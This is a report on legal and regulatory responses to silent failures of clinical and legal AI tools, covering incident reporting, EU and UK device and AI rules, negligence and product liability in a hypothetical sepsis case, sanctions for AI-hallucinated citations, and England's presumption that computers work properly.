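Hospitals can also report to ECRI, which has run a free, confidential channel for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. ECRI (2026) extended the channel to AI in August 2026. It accepts reports of errors, malfunctions and near misses. ECRI's specialists investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a danger, they send a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

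Reporting to ECRI fills part of the gap left by the FDA. A clinic can report that an AI tool invented a symptom in a note without showing that the tool is legally a device or that a patient was seriously harmed. Confidentiality may also encourage staff who fear blame to report failures. According to TechTarget, ECRI says that complicated reporting systems and a lack of psychological safety lead to underreporting. But reports are voluntary, and ECRI can't order a company to correct its product.

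ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and people who had seen an AI error may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the proportion who were unsure is notable because most respondents' jobs involve knowing about such errors.

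The network had begun receiving reports by November 2026, according to Health Data Management. The same month, a contract was announced for ECRI to evaluate AI devices in real use for the FDA. This work could supply the missing total number of uses, since a hospital that records every use can calculate an error rate.

### Device rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers silent failure better than the American rule does. Its definition of an incident includes deterioration in a device's performance. It also requires manufacturers to report trends, meaning a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious but could together change the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer that found a steady rise in missed fractures might have to report it even if no single patient had suffered serious harm, though it would still need labels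 to find the rise.

When a manufacturer corrects a device for safety reasons, the regulation requires it to send users a field safety notice, which national authorities publish. Ren and colleagues collected these notices from 18 countries, including the UK and Switzerland. They found 686 relevant notices for AI devices on the FDA's list, but several countries had published the same warning, so removing duplicates left only 179.

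| Public warnings about the device | Devices | Recalled in the US |
|---|---|---|
| **European notice and FDA event report** | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| **European notice only** | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| **FDA event report only** | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| **Neither** | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Devices with a European notice were more likely to have an American recall than those with only a report in MAUDE. This is partly because a notice announces a correction, which may be the same one the FDA calls a recall. An American hospital could still benefit from watching the European notices, since one may concern a product it uses.

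In Great Britain, manufacturers report serious incidents to the MHRA, the regulator that confirmed the QRISK2 fault. Rules in force since June 2025 specify in more detail how manufacturers must monitor devices after sale and require them to report trends. Patients and clinicians can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. As in the US, software that doesn't count as a medical device falls outside this system.

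### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The developer must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limits and how people should oversee it. The developer must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, and report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. A deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authority.

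These duties don't apply yet. The original dates were August 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. For clinical and legal tools, the position is roughly this:

| | High-risk under the Act | Duties apply from | Where serious incidents go |
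|---|---|---|---|
| **AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment** | Yes | 2 August 2028 | Mostly to the device regulator |
| **A tool that helps a judge research or apply the law** | Yes, with exceptions for minor tasks | 2 December 2027 | To the authority that enforces the Act |
| **A research tool that a lawyer uses for a client** | Generally no | No date | Nowhere |

For medical devices, the Act as passed leaves most incidents to the existing device rules so that manufacturers don't have to report the same injury twice. It adds a requirement to report incidents that breach legal protections for fundamental rights, which might include a diagnostic tool discriminating against a group of patients. Solaiman argues that the Act largely ignores patients and that its protections have little relevance to health care. This criticism seems fair for incident reporting, where the Act changes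 little for a hospital, but too harsh for the duty to monitor performance after sale, which could reveal a loss of accuracy.

The change is larger for courts because they have no comparable system. If a tool gave a judge an invented precedent and the judge relied on it, the developer might have to report the event as a breach of the right to a fair trial, depending on how authorities interpret the definition. Authorities would also have to learn of the error, and a judge who knew about it might not want to admit having relied on it.

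### Legal tools without a regulator

Most legal research tools fall in the third row of the table, in the US and the UK as well as the EU. No agency approves them before sale, and no law specific to them requires developers to report false citations or publish a recall. A consumer protection authority can act on false advertising, as the Texas attorney general did over Pieces Technologies' claims to hospitals, but that covers a company's claims about its product, not each failure.

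Public scoring tools sometimes have more oversight than the products that lawyers buy. A yearly published review exposed the scoring errors in US federal prisons, but no such review exists for lawyers' products.

The nearest thing law has to an incident database is Charlotin's collection of court decisions. Unlike MAUDE and ECRI's network, it records what a court said about a person who relied on false content, and often doesn't name the tool. When the tool isn't named, its developer can't use the entry to find a fault, and other customers can't use it to check their own work.

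Errors that a lawyer catches before filing leave no public trace. If ten firms each notice the same research tool presenting an overruled case as good law, each may tell the supplier, but none can know about the other nine. A bar association or law library could run a reporting channel like ECRI's, which would take confidential reports, reproduce the errors and notify other users. Reproducing an error is easier in law than in medicine, because an investigator can put the same question to the tool without a patient's record. Lawyers would have to remove clients' details before reporting, and suppliers would have to keep old versions of their tools available for testing.

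## Duties and liability in medicine

A regulator can press a developer to correct a fault, but a patient who wants compensation usually has to sue. In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a sepsis tool from an outside developer. An update on 1 March causes the tool to assume a normal value when a patient has no result for lactate, a substance that often rises in the blood during severe infection. This fault lowers the tool's sensitivity from 80% to 70%. On 10 April the developer's engineers confirm the fault after a complaint from another hospital, but the company leaves the repair for its next release and tells no customers.

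On 2 May a woman called Anna arrives with an infection. No alert appears, and her doctor treats her for something minor. By morning she is in septic shock, and although she survives, she loses a foot.

To win a negligence claim in the US or England, a patient must prove that a defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused their injury. The patient must show that each element is more likely than not.

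| | What Anna has to prove | Why silence makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor** | A competent doctor would have recognised sepsis without an alert | The doctor had no sign that the tool was wrong |
| **Hospital** | Reasonable checks would have exposed the fault | One patient's case doesn't reveal it, and the hospital may not have kept the scores |
| **Developer** | It knew of the danger, and a warning would have prevented the injury | The evidence is in the developer's own files |

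### The doctor

The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the same situation. The lack of an AI alert doesn't excuse a doctor from examining the patient. If a patient whose sepsis was missed was confused and had low blood pressure, a competent doctor would probably have suspected sepsis without an alert, and the patient has a good claim. If the patient had only a slight fever, the doctor probably met the standard.

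The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has raised a similar situation, in which a tool makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the doctor may be unable to check which results the tool used.

The standard of care may also change. Solaiman expects that if AI proves more accurate than doctors, courts will have to consider whether its recommendations should become the standard. If the recommendations did become the standard, doctors would take a greater legal risk by overruling a tool, even when the tool was faulty.

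### The hospital

A hospital is normally liable for its employees' mistakes, but many American doctors are independent contractors. Courts in many states also recognise that hospitals have their own duties, including reasonable care in choosing and maintaining equipment. For a sepsis tool, this could mean testing it on local patients, checking it after each update and telling staff about its known limits.

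Anna's hospital did not know about the fault, so she has to argue that it should have known. A small set of test records, including one without a lactate result, would have exposed the fault on the day of the update. The hospital could reply that many others monitor their tools no better, as the 2024 survey of American hospitals suggests.

Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

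Anna could also point to guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. In September 2025 the Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, advised hospitals to test AI tools locally, monitor them according to their risk and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so ignoring it doesn't prove negligence. But an expert witness can cite it to show that the risk was well known and a practical remedy existed.

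New California laws will hold hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for how AI behaves in patient care, according to the lawyers Pitts and Hennessy (2026) in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*.

### The developer's duty to warn

Anna's strongest claim is against the developer, because it knew about the problem. She could argue that the update was defective, though American courts have not settled whether software counts as a "product". She could also argue that the developer failed to warn users. In many states, a manufacturer has a duty to warn even after the sale if it knows of a substantial risk, can identify the users and can reach them with a warning they can act on. The developer had a customer list, and a hospital that received a warning on 10 April could have gone back to the previous version.

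Federal law bars many liability claims over devices that the FDA approved through its most demanding process. Most AI devices reached the market through a less demanding process, and federal law usually does not bar such claims over them.

The developer may then invoke the learned-intermediary rule, under which a manufacturer can warn the doctor instead of the patient. The reasoning behind the rule depends on four premises:

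1. The doctor receives the warning.
2. The doctor understands it well enough to apply it to a particular patient.
3. The doctor decides whether to use the product for that patient.
4. The doctor can explain the risk to the patient.

The first premise is false in Anna's case, so the defence fails. The rule still requires a warning and changes only who must receive it.

The other premises are weak even when a developer sends a warning. On the second, Solaiman quotes the legal scholar Price, who asks whether the rule must give way because doctors cannot understand all the technologies they use. The third fits a drug or an implant, which a doctor chooses for one patient, but a hospital usually switches on a sepsis tool for a whole ward, and the doctor may not know that it has scored the patient. The fourth fails with the others, because doctors can't explain a risk to patients if nobody has explained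 it to them.

Suppose instead that the developer had written to the hospital's IT department, which filed the letter. Anna would have a weaker claim against the developer, which could argue that it had warned a suitable intermediary, and a stronger claim against the hospital. A limit described only in a manual raises the same problem, as with Epic's advice to disregard some scores in the first hour. Whether such a warning is adequate depends on how likely it was to reach the people who needed it.

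### Proof that the fault caused the injury

Even if the developer admits the fault, Anna has to show that it affected her. Among 100 patients with sepsis, the tool used to miss 20 and now misses 30. If the fault only added misses, it accounts for 10 of those 30. The chance that it caused Anna's missed alert is therefore:

(0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33

A one-in-three chance is less than "more likely than not", so on these figures alone all 30 patients would lose their claims, even though the fault affected 10 of them. If sensitivity starts at 80%, the chance that the fault caused a given miss exceeds one half only if sensitivity falls below 60%, so that the fault more than doubles the misses. Some American courts have used the same doubling test in cases about toxic chemicals.

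If the hospital had kept Anna's inputs, an expert could settle this point by running them through the corrected software. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, argues that without a record of the software version and its output, neither a hospital's own review nor a court can determine what caused the harm. Courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence, but generally only if it should have expected a lawsuit. A hospital that routinely deletes its scores after 30 days, before anyone suspects a fault, would probably avoid a penalty.

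Even if the corrected software produces an alert, Anna must still prove that the alert would have saved her foot. If staff act in time on 80% of alerts, and early treatment prevents this injury in 60% of patients, the chance is 48%, and she narrowly loses. Some US states would let her claim for the lost chance itself, so she would recover $480,000 for an injury valued at $1 million. England's highest court rejected that approach for medical injuries in 2005.

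Anna also needs the developer's internal emails and test results. An American court can order a company to hand these over once a lawsuit is under way, but many states require a patient to get a medical expert's support before suing or soon afterwards. The expert would have to assess a tool that only its developer can examine. Companies can also resist inspection of their algorithms by claiming they are trade secrets. If the developer never announces the fault, Anna has no reason to suspect the software, and the time limit for suing may pass.

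Solaiman notes that New Zealand and the Nordic countries have schemes that compensate patients without finding anyone liable. Under such a scheme, Anna would not have to prove that the developer knew anything. But the scheme would still require a link between her treatment and her injury, so the missing scores would remain a problem.

### Rulings and pending cases

American courts have given little guidance on clinical AI. In a 2023 wrongful-death case about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, which came before the Alabama Supreme Court, the software developer was not held liable. According to Bettelheim, this was because the software's licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

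That reasoning resembles the learned-intermediary rule and has the same weakness. A doctor can question a wrong result, but in Anna's case the failure was a missing alert, so there was no result to question. The Alabama decision also doesn't bind courts in other states.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He also considers proving fault inside an opaque model an unsolved problem. The TruDi lawsuits in Texas could test both points, but they were still pending when Reuters reported on them in February 2026.

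### Telling patients about errors

A duty of candour requires a hospital or clinician to tell patients when something has gone wrong with their care. NHS hospitals in England have had this duty by law since 2014. If an incident causes significant harm, the hospital must tell the patient, apologise and give a written account. The US has no single national law, but some states, including Pennsylvania, require hospitals to notify patients of serious events in writing.

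A hospital can be candid only about what it knows. In May, Anna's hospital could honestly tell her only that her infection had worsened quickly. If the developer announced the fault in July, the hospital would have to look back through its cases and contact her. The developer usually has no relationship with the patient and would leave this to the hospital, so by not disclosing the fault in April, it also delays what the hospital can tell her.

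Deciding what to tell the 30 patients is harder if the hospital has no stored scores, and waiting for proof in each case would mean telling none of them. For any one patient, the fault probably made no difference. The hospital should still tell all 30 about it, with an honest estimate of the odds that it affected them, because they may need further care or want to seek advice before a time limit passes.

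California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires disclosure when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

| | Duty of candour | Notice of AI use |
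|---|---|---|
| **When it applies** | After harm from an incident | Whenever AI produces a covered message |
| **What the patient learns** | What went wrong | That AI was involved |
| **How it would help Anna** | She could learn why no alert appeared | It would not, because the sepsis tool sends her no message |

A notice of AI use is the same before and after a fault, so it can't alert patients to one, though they can learn from it whom to ask. The exemption for reviewed messages also relies on human reviewers, who miss many errors.

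### The dispute over responsibility in 2026

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency asked how to assess their risks and monitor them after sale, including the underlying models that other companies supply. The paper sets no policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments.

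Groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA can require testing and monitoring, but it can't decide who compensates Anna, which is mostly a matter of state law. Its requirements would still affect her case, because a developer that broke one would be easier to sue.

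Doctors considered clear liability rules the most important regulatory step for building trust in AI, according to a survey the AMA (2026) published in March. Of the doctors surveyed, 81% used AI at work. In October the AMA released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical tasks. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it recommends assigning accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

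In a paper later that month, the AMA set out separate responsibilities for doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. It argued that doctors shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm caused by AI when so much of the technology is outside their control (Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also criticised indemnification clauses (Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Under such a clause, a customer promises to cover some of the supplier's legal losses. If Anna's hospital had signed a broad one, it could have to pay for a fault that the developer had hidden from it.

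On 9 November the AMA's governing assembly adopted a policy that puts liability for defective AI products on the companies that make or sell them. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will also seek legal protection for doctors who decline to use a tool or follow its advice. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants to protect doctors who use a tool as intended, require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits, and hold hospitals responsible for harm caused by products they make staff use.

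These protections would cover doctors whether they followed a tool or rejected it. That is fair when the fault was undisclosed, as in Anna's case, because her doctor had no way to find it. But broad protections could also cover a doctor who missed obvious signs of sepsis because the tool gave no alert. A narrower rule would protect doctors only if nobody had told them about the fault and a competent examination would not have compensated for it. Negligence law already comes close to this, so the main benefit to doctors would be fewer lawsuits.

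Most of the response from developers and their allies has been about regulation. AdvaMed still wants the FDA to keep its current approach and to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, accepts in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that evaluations should identify where a system performs reliably and where it doesn't. But it wants the FDA to consider "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" when judging a device's risk.

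The Chamber and the AMA disagree most about how much a reviewing doctor protects the patient. The Chamber says that a qualified doctor who reviews the output before it reaches the patient can lower the risk, while the AMA argues that the doctor often can't prevent the harm. The evidence on human review supports the AMA when the output looks normal and the doctor can't see the inputs. The Chamber's argument is stronger when the output is a draft and the doctor has time to check it against a source.

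Hospitals go too far if they want developers to do all the monitoring. A developer can test its updates, but usually only the hospital knows which patients turned out to have sepsis. It makes more sense to divide responsibility by cause:

| Cause of the missed alert | Who could have found it first | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A faulty update** | The developer | The developer |
| **A change in the hospital's patients** | The hospital, using confirmed cases | The hospital, and the developer if it withheld data needed for monitoring |
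| **A known limit that never reached the ward** | The hospital | The hospital |
| **Clear signs of sepsis that the doctor overlooked** | The doctor | The doctor, and usually the hospital as employer |

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Becker's Hospital Review cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the European region reported liability standards for errors by AI in health care. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, passed in 2024, explicitly treats software as a product. Patients who sue a developer under it will have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their injury, but they won't have to prove that the developer was careless.

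The directive deals with missing evidence in two ways. First, a patient who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. According to Solaiman, the EU's top court has had to weigh such secrets against people's right to meaningful information about automated decisions.

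Second, the court must presume some facts unless the developer disproves them:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| **The product was defective** | The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence after an order |
| **The product was defective** | It broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury |
| **The product was defective** | An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use |
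| **The defect caused the injury** | The product was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect |
| **Either or both** | Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and the patient shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

The third row will rarely help with a silent failure, because the malfunction is not obvious. The fourth could change the result in Anna's case. The emails from 10 April would help to prove the defect, and septic shock is a typical result when a tool misses sepsis. The court could then presume that the fault caused her injury, despite the odds of one in three. To rebut this, the developer would want to show that the corrected software would not have produced an alert either. It would need her inputs to do so, so missing records would now weaken the developer's case instead of Anna's.

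Courts will have to decide how far a developer can rebut the presumption with statistics alone, and how likely a defect must be under the rule in the last row.

A developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so a licence like the one in the Alabama case would not protect it. A doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer also remains liable for defects caused by later updates under its control.

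The directive covers claims against manufacturers and some other suppliers, such as importers. Anna would still have to sue the doctor or the hospital under national law, without these presumptions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law to ease claims based on fault in the use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

A hospital could still lawfully delete an AI system's logs long before a patient learns of a fault. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, as Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes. But the Product Liability Directive gives patients three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, of the injury, the defect and who is responsible.

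The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, although a substantial update to an older product may count as a new product. Older products otherwise stay under the 1985 directive, which has no such presumptions and does not mention software. Anna's injury in May 2026 would therefore fall under the old rules.

Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a patient there can't enforce the directive directly against a private developer. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state for the delay.

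## Duties of lawyers and courts

Anna would have to prove an injury before anyone owed her compensation, but a court can punish a lawyer for a tool's error as soon as it appears in a filing, even if the error harms nobody. Silent failure can also affect the evidence in a trial, because courts sometimes accept a computer's output as evidence against the defendant.

### The lawyer's duties

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their binding rules on the ABA's model. Four of the duties it covers bear on silent failure:

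| | What the lawyer must do | Why silence makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | Understand the tool's limits and check its output as far as the task requires | A fluent answer gives no reason to check |
| **Candour to the court** | Never knowingly make a false statement, and correct one on discovering it | The lawyer believes the statement is true |
| **Supervision** | Set policies on AI and make sure that staff follow them | The supervisor sees only a polished draft |
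| **Communication** | Tell the client about AI use if the client asks, or if the output will influence an important decision | The client can't judge the output either |

Under the opinion, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not read every contract in the full set. This is reasonable only while the tool stays the same. If the supplier changes the model, the lawyer has not tested the version now in use.

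Supervision failed in *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a federal case in Alabama. In an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026), Judge Manasco criticised both the partner who had filed invented law and the law firm. The firm paid for the AI tool and encouraged its lawyers to use it, but did not explain how it enforced any policy on responsible use.

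The leading English ruling is *Ayinde* (2025), in which the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. She denied using AI, and the court concluded that she had either invented the cases or falsely denied using AI. In the other, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

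The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation. It also held that guidance alone was not enough. Heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners must take practical measures, and in future cases the court will ask whether they did. This extends responsibility beyond the person who signed the document to the firm, which chooses the tool and decides how much time its lawyers have to check the results.

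### When a lawyer must correct an error

Under the ABA's model rules, a lawyer must correct a false statement of material fact or law they made to the court. The duty depends on actual knowledge, so it begins when the lawyer discovers the error, and it lasts until the proceedings end.

The client has a separate right to know. In Formal Opinion 481 (2018), the ABA advised that a lawyer must promptly tell a current client about a material error. An error is material if it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or if it would reasonably make the client consider changing lawyers. In *Rivera*, the lawyer claimed he had kept his clients fully informed, but Manasco believed Dulce Rivera, one of the plaintiffs, who said he had not told her about the trouble his use of AI had caused.

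Neither duty requires a firm to review all the past work that a fault may have affected. Suppose a firm learns in October that its research tool has treated overruled cases as good law since March. It must correct its filings in cases that are still open and tell current clients whose matters the fault may have harmed. But Opinion 481 does not extend to former clients, so a client who lost in June and then left the firm may never hear of the fault. After the QRISK2 error, NHS England told GPs to contact every patient whose score had been wrong by a clinically significant amount. Law firms should likewise contact affected clients whose cases have closed, at least where the client could still appeal.

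### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

In US federal courts, the main rule on false citations is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its arguments rest on existing law or on serious reasons for changing it. Judge Failla explains in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case in New York, that lawyers must at least read the cases they cite. A federal judge in New York who raises the matter without a request from the other side can impose sanctions only for bad faith, which includes deliberately avoiding the truth.

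| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **20 June 2025** | Steven Feldman, the lawyer for Affable Avenue, files a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which do not exist |
| **22 June** | Joel MacMull, who represents another defendant, emails him a list of the errors |
| **24 June** | Feldman claims that he has already told the court, which is false |
| **26 June** | MacMull tells the court |
| **11 July** | Feldman's explanation to the court includes a quotation that is not in the case he discusses |
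| **18 July** | Failla warns him that new technology does not excuse him from verifying his cases |
| **8 August** | He submits a proposed reply brief that cites another nonexistent case |
| **22 August** | Failla questions him under oath |
| **5 February 2026** | She enters default judgment against his client |
| **9 October 2026** | She awards $38,877.59 in fees and costs against Feldman |

Feldman had no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis and said he didn't have time to use them at a law library. By his own account, he ran the first brief through three rounds of AI checks and mistook the errors they introduced for corrections. Judge Failla did not believe this account, but even if it was true, Feldman had broken Rule 11 by citing cases he had not read. In August, he could have copied the correct citation from his own earlier letter, but the citation he used led to an unrelated criminal appeal.

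Failla found that Feldman either knew his method would produce false citations or was aware of a high probability that it would. She considered a lesser penalty, but gave heavy weight to the fact that he had persisted after repeated warnings.

Affable lost the case by default because of its lawyer's conduct. Rule 11 does not let a court fine a client for its lawyer's unsupported legal arguments, but losing by default can cost far more than a fine. Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue Feldman for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). It would normally have to prove that it would have done better with a competent lawyer, which is the same kind of causation problem that Anna faces.

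The fees were for MacMull's work. According to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he asked for $43,086.59, and Failla cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman worked alone and had limited means. At the approved rate of $575 an hour, the figures imply about 73 hours of work, including time spent on the fee claim. Failla reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report an opponent's false citations.

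### Whether sanctions deter silent failure

Sanctions did not stop Feldman, and others have also persisted after sanctions or criticism. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes the *LiveVideo* litigation, in which a New York federal court imposed sanctions in September 2025, though not for using AI as such. The plaintiff was still filing hallucinated citations in April 2026. In an Alabama bankruptcy case, a lawyer from one of the largest US firms responded to criticism of her false quotations with a motion containing more false citations. Her firm paid over $55,000 of the other side's fees, according to The National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*.

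These cases can't show that deterrence fails in general, because judges don't write opinions about lawyers who read about a sanction and then checked every citation.

A rough calculation suggests where sanctions should work best:

Expected penalty = chance of an error × chance that a court catches it × size of the penalty

Suppose checking a brief costs $1,200 of a lawyer's time, and an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of citing an invented case. If courts catch half of these errors, a $10,000 penalty has an expected cost of $500, and the penalty would have to reach $24,000 to justify checking. If misread cases are equally likely but courts catch only a tenth of them, the penalty would have to be $120,000. Sanctions also damage a lawyer's reputation, which this calculation leaves out, but they are still the weakest deterrent for the errors that are hardest to notice.

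Sanctions can make lawyers check an AI tool's output more, but they don't make the tool more accurate. Failla did not decide which product had produced the false citations, so her opinion does not identify a fault that a developer could fix. Lawyers who fear sanctions may pay for a more accurate tool, which would put pressure on suppliers, but only if lawyers can compare error rates. Paying opponents for finding errors also does little when neither side has a lawyer.

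### Suppliers' promises and terms

Magesh and colleagues recorded that LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The word "linked" narrows the claim considerably, because an answer can misstate a real case and still carry a working link to it. The advertisement could therefore be literally true of a misgrounded answer.

Suppliers usually promise much less in contracts than in advertisements. According to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, they have long stated in software contracts that they do not warrant that the software will be "uninterrupted or error free". In the consumer terms it adopted in late 2024, OpenAI told users to check output for accuracy and not to treat it as a sole source of truth. It also capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past year.

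Legal action against suppliers has had mixed results. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence.

In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters, and it invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong.

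A sanctioned lawyer who sued the supplier of a research tool would face similar disclaimers. The supplier could also argue that Rule 11 made the lawyer responsible for reading the cases. That argument is good when the tool invents a citation but poor when the supplier has advertised an accuracy it never measured, because the lawyer may have relied on that claim in buying the product and deciding how closely to check it.

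### Certificates of checked citations

Some courts require lawyers to certify how they used AI. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, introduced one of the first such requirements in 2023. The Supreme Court of New South Wales set a stricter rule in February 2025. An author who uses AI to prepare written arguments must verify in the document that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. The author may not rely only on another AI tool for this check, which rules out the method Feldman described.

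Such certificates may add little for lawyers in US federal courts, because under Rule 11 a lawyer's signature already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry. The Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate in 2023 and dropped it the next year. But a certificate could help people without a lawyer, who may never have heard of Rule 11. It also makes it harder for filers to claim later that they didn't know about the risk. Like any check of the citations themselves, it doesn't detect omissions.

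### The English presumption about computers

In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as the current common-law position. Whoever disputes the computer's output must first produce some reason to doubt it, and the side relying on the output must then prove that the computer was working properly.

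Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require prosecutors to show that the computer that produced their evidence was operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and the repeal took effect in 2000. In Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the barrister Paul Marshall traces the change to two false beliefs: that most computer errors are apparent to the operator, which would make silent failures rare, and that most result from what the operator typed in.

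The presumption also takes no account of how cases reach court. Prosecutors look only at accounts that show a shortfall, so a system's general reliability is weak evidence of whether it is right in the cases before the jury. Suppose a system produces 10,000 monthly accounts, of which ten show a shortfall because somebody stole money and ten show one because of a software fault. The system is right 99.9% of the time, yet half of the people whose accounts show a shortfall are innocent.

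### Horizon

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, was conventional software, not AI. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 and prosecuted sub-postmasters, who run local branches, for shortfalls in Horizon's figures. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the change in the law that meant it no longer had to show that Horizon worked. The Post Office knew of bugs that sub-postmasters could not see, but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

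Mr Justice Fraser's 2019 judgment in the sub-postmasters' civil case includes notes of a 2010 meeting between the Post Office and Fujitsu about one such fault. The failure was silent because Horizon gave no prompt when a branch's accounts failed to match, so the sub-postmaster would believe that the books balanced. The fault was kept from the branches, and the notes include a warning that wider knowledge of it could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures.

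Computer Weekly points out that a defendant without access to a computer system is unlikely to have the evidence needed to rebut the presumption that the system was working correctly. A sub-postmaster could show the jury that money seemed to be missing but could not show why.

In 2024 Parliament passed an Act to overturn about 900 convictions based on Horizon (Flinders, *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*). The Act did not cover users of Capture, an earlier Post Office program. Forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had also caused shortfalls. But its users must appeal one by one, and few people keep their paperwork for 25 years. No Capture conviction had been overturned when the House of Lords debated the issue.

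### Reform in England

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and wants to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output. In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

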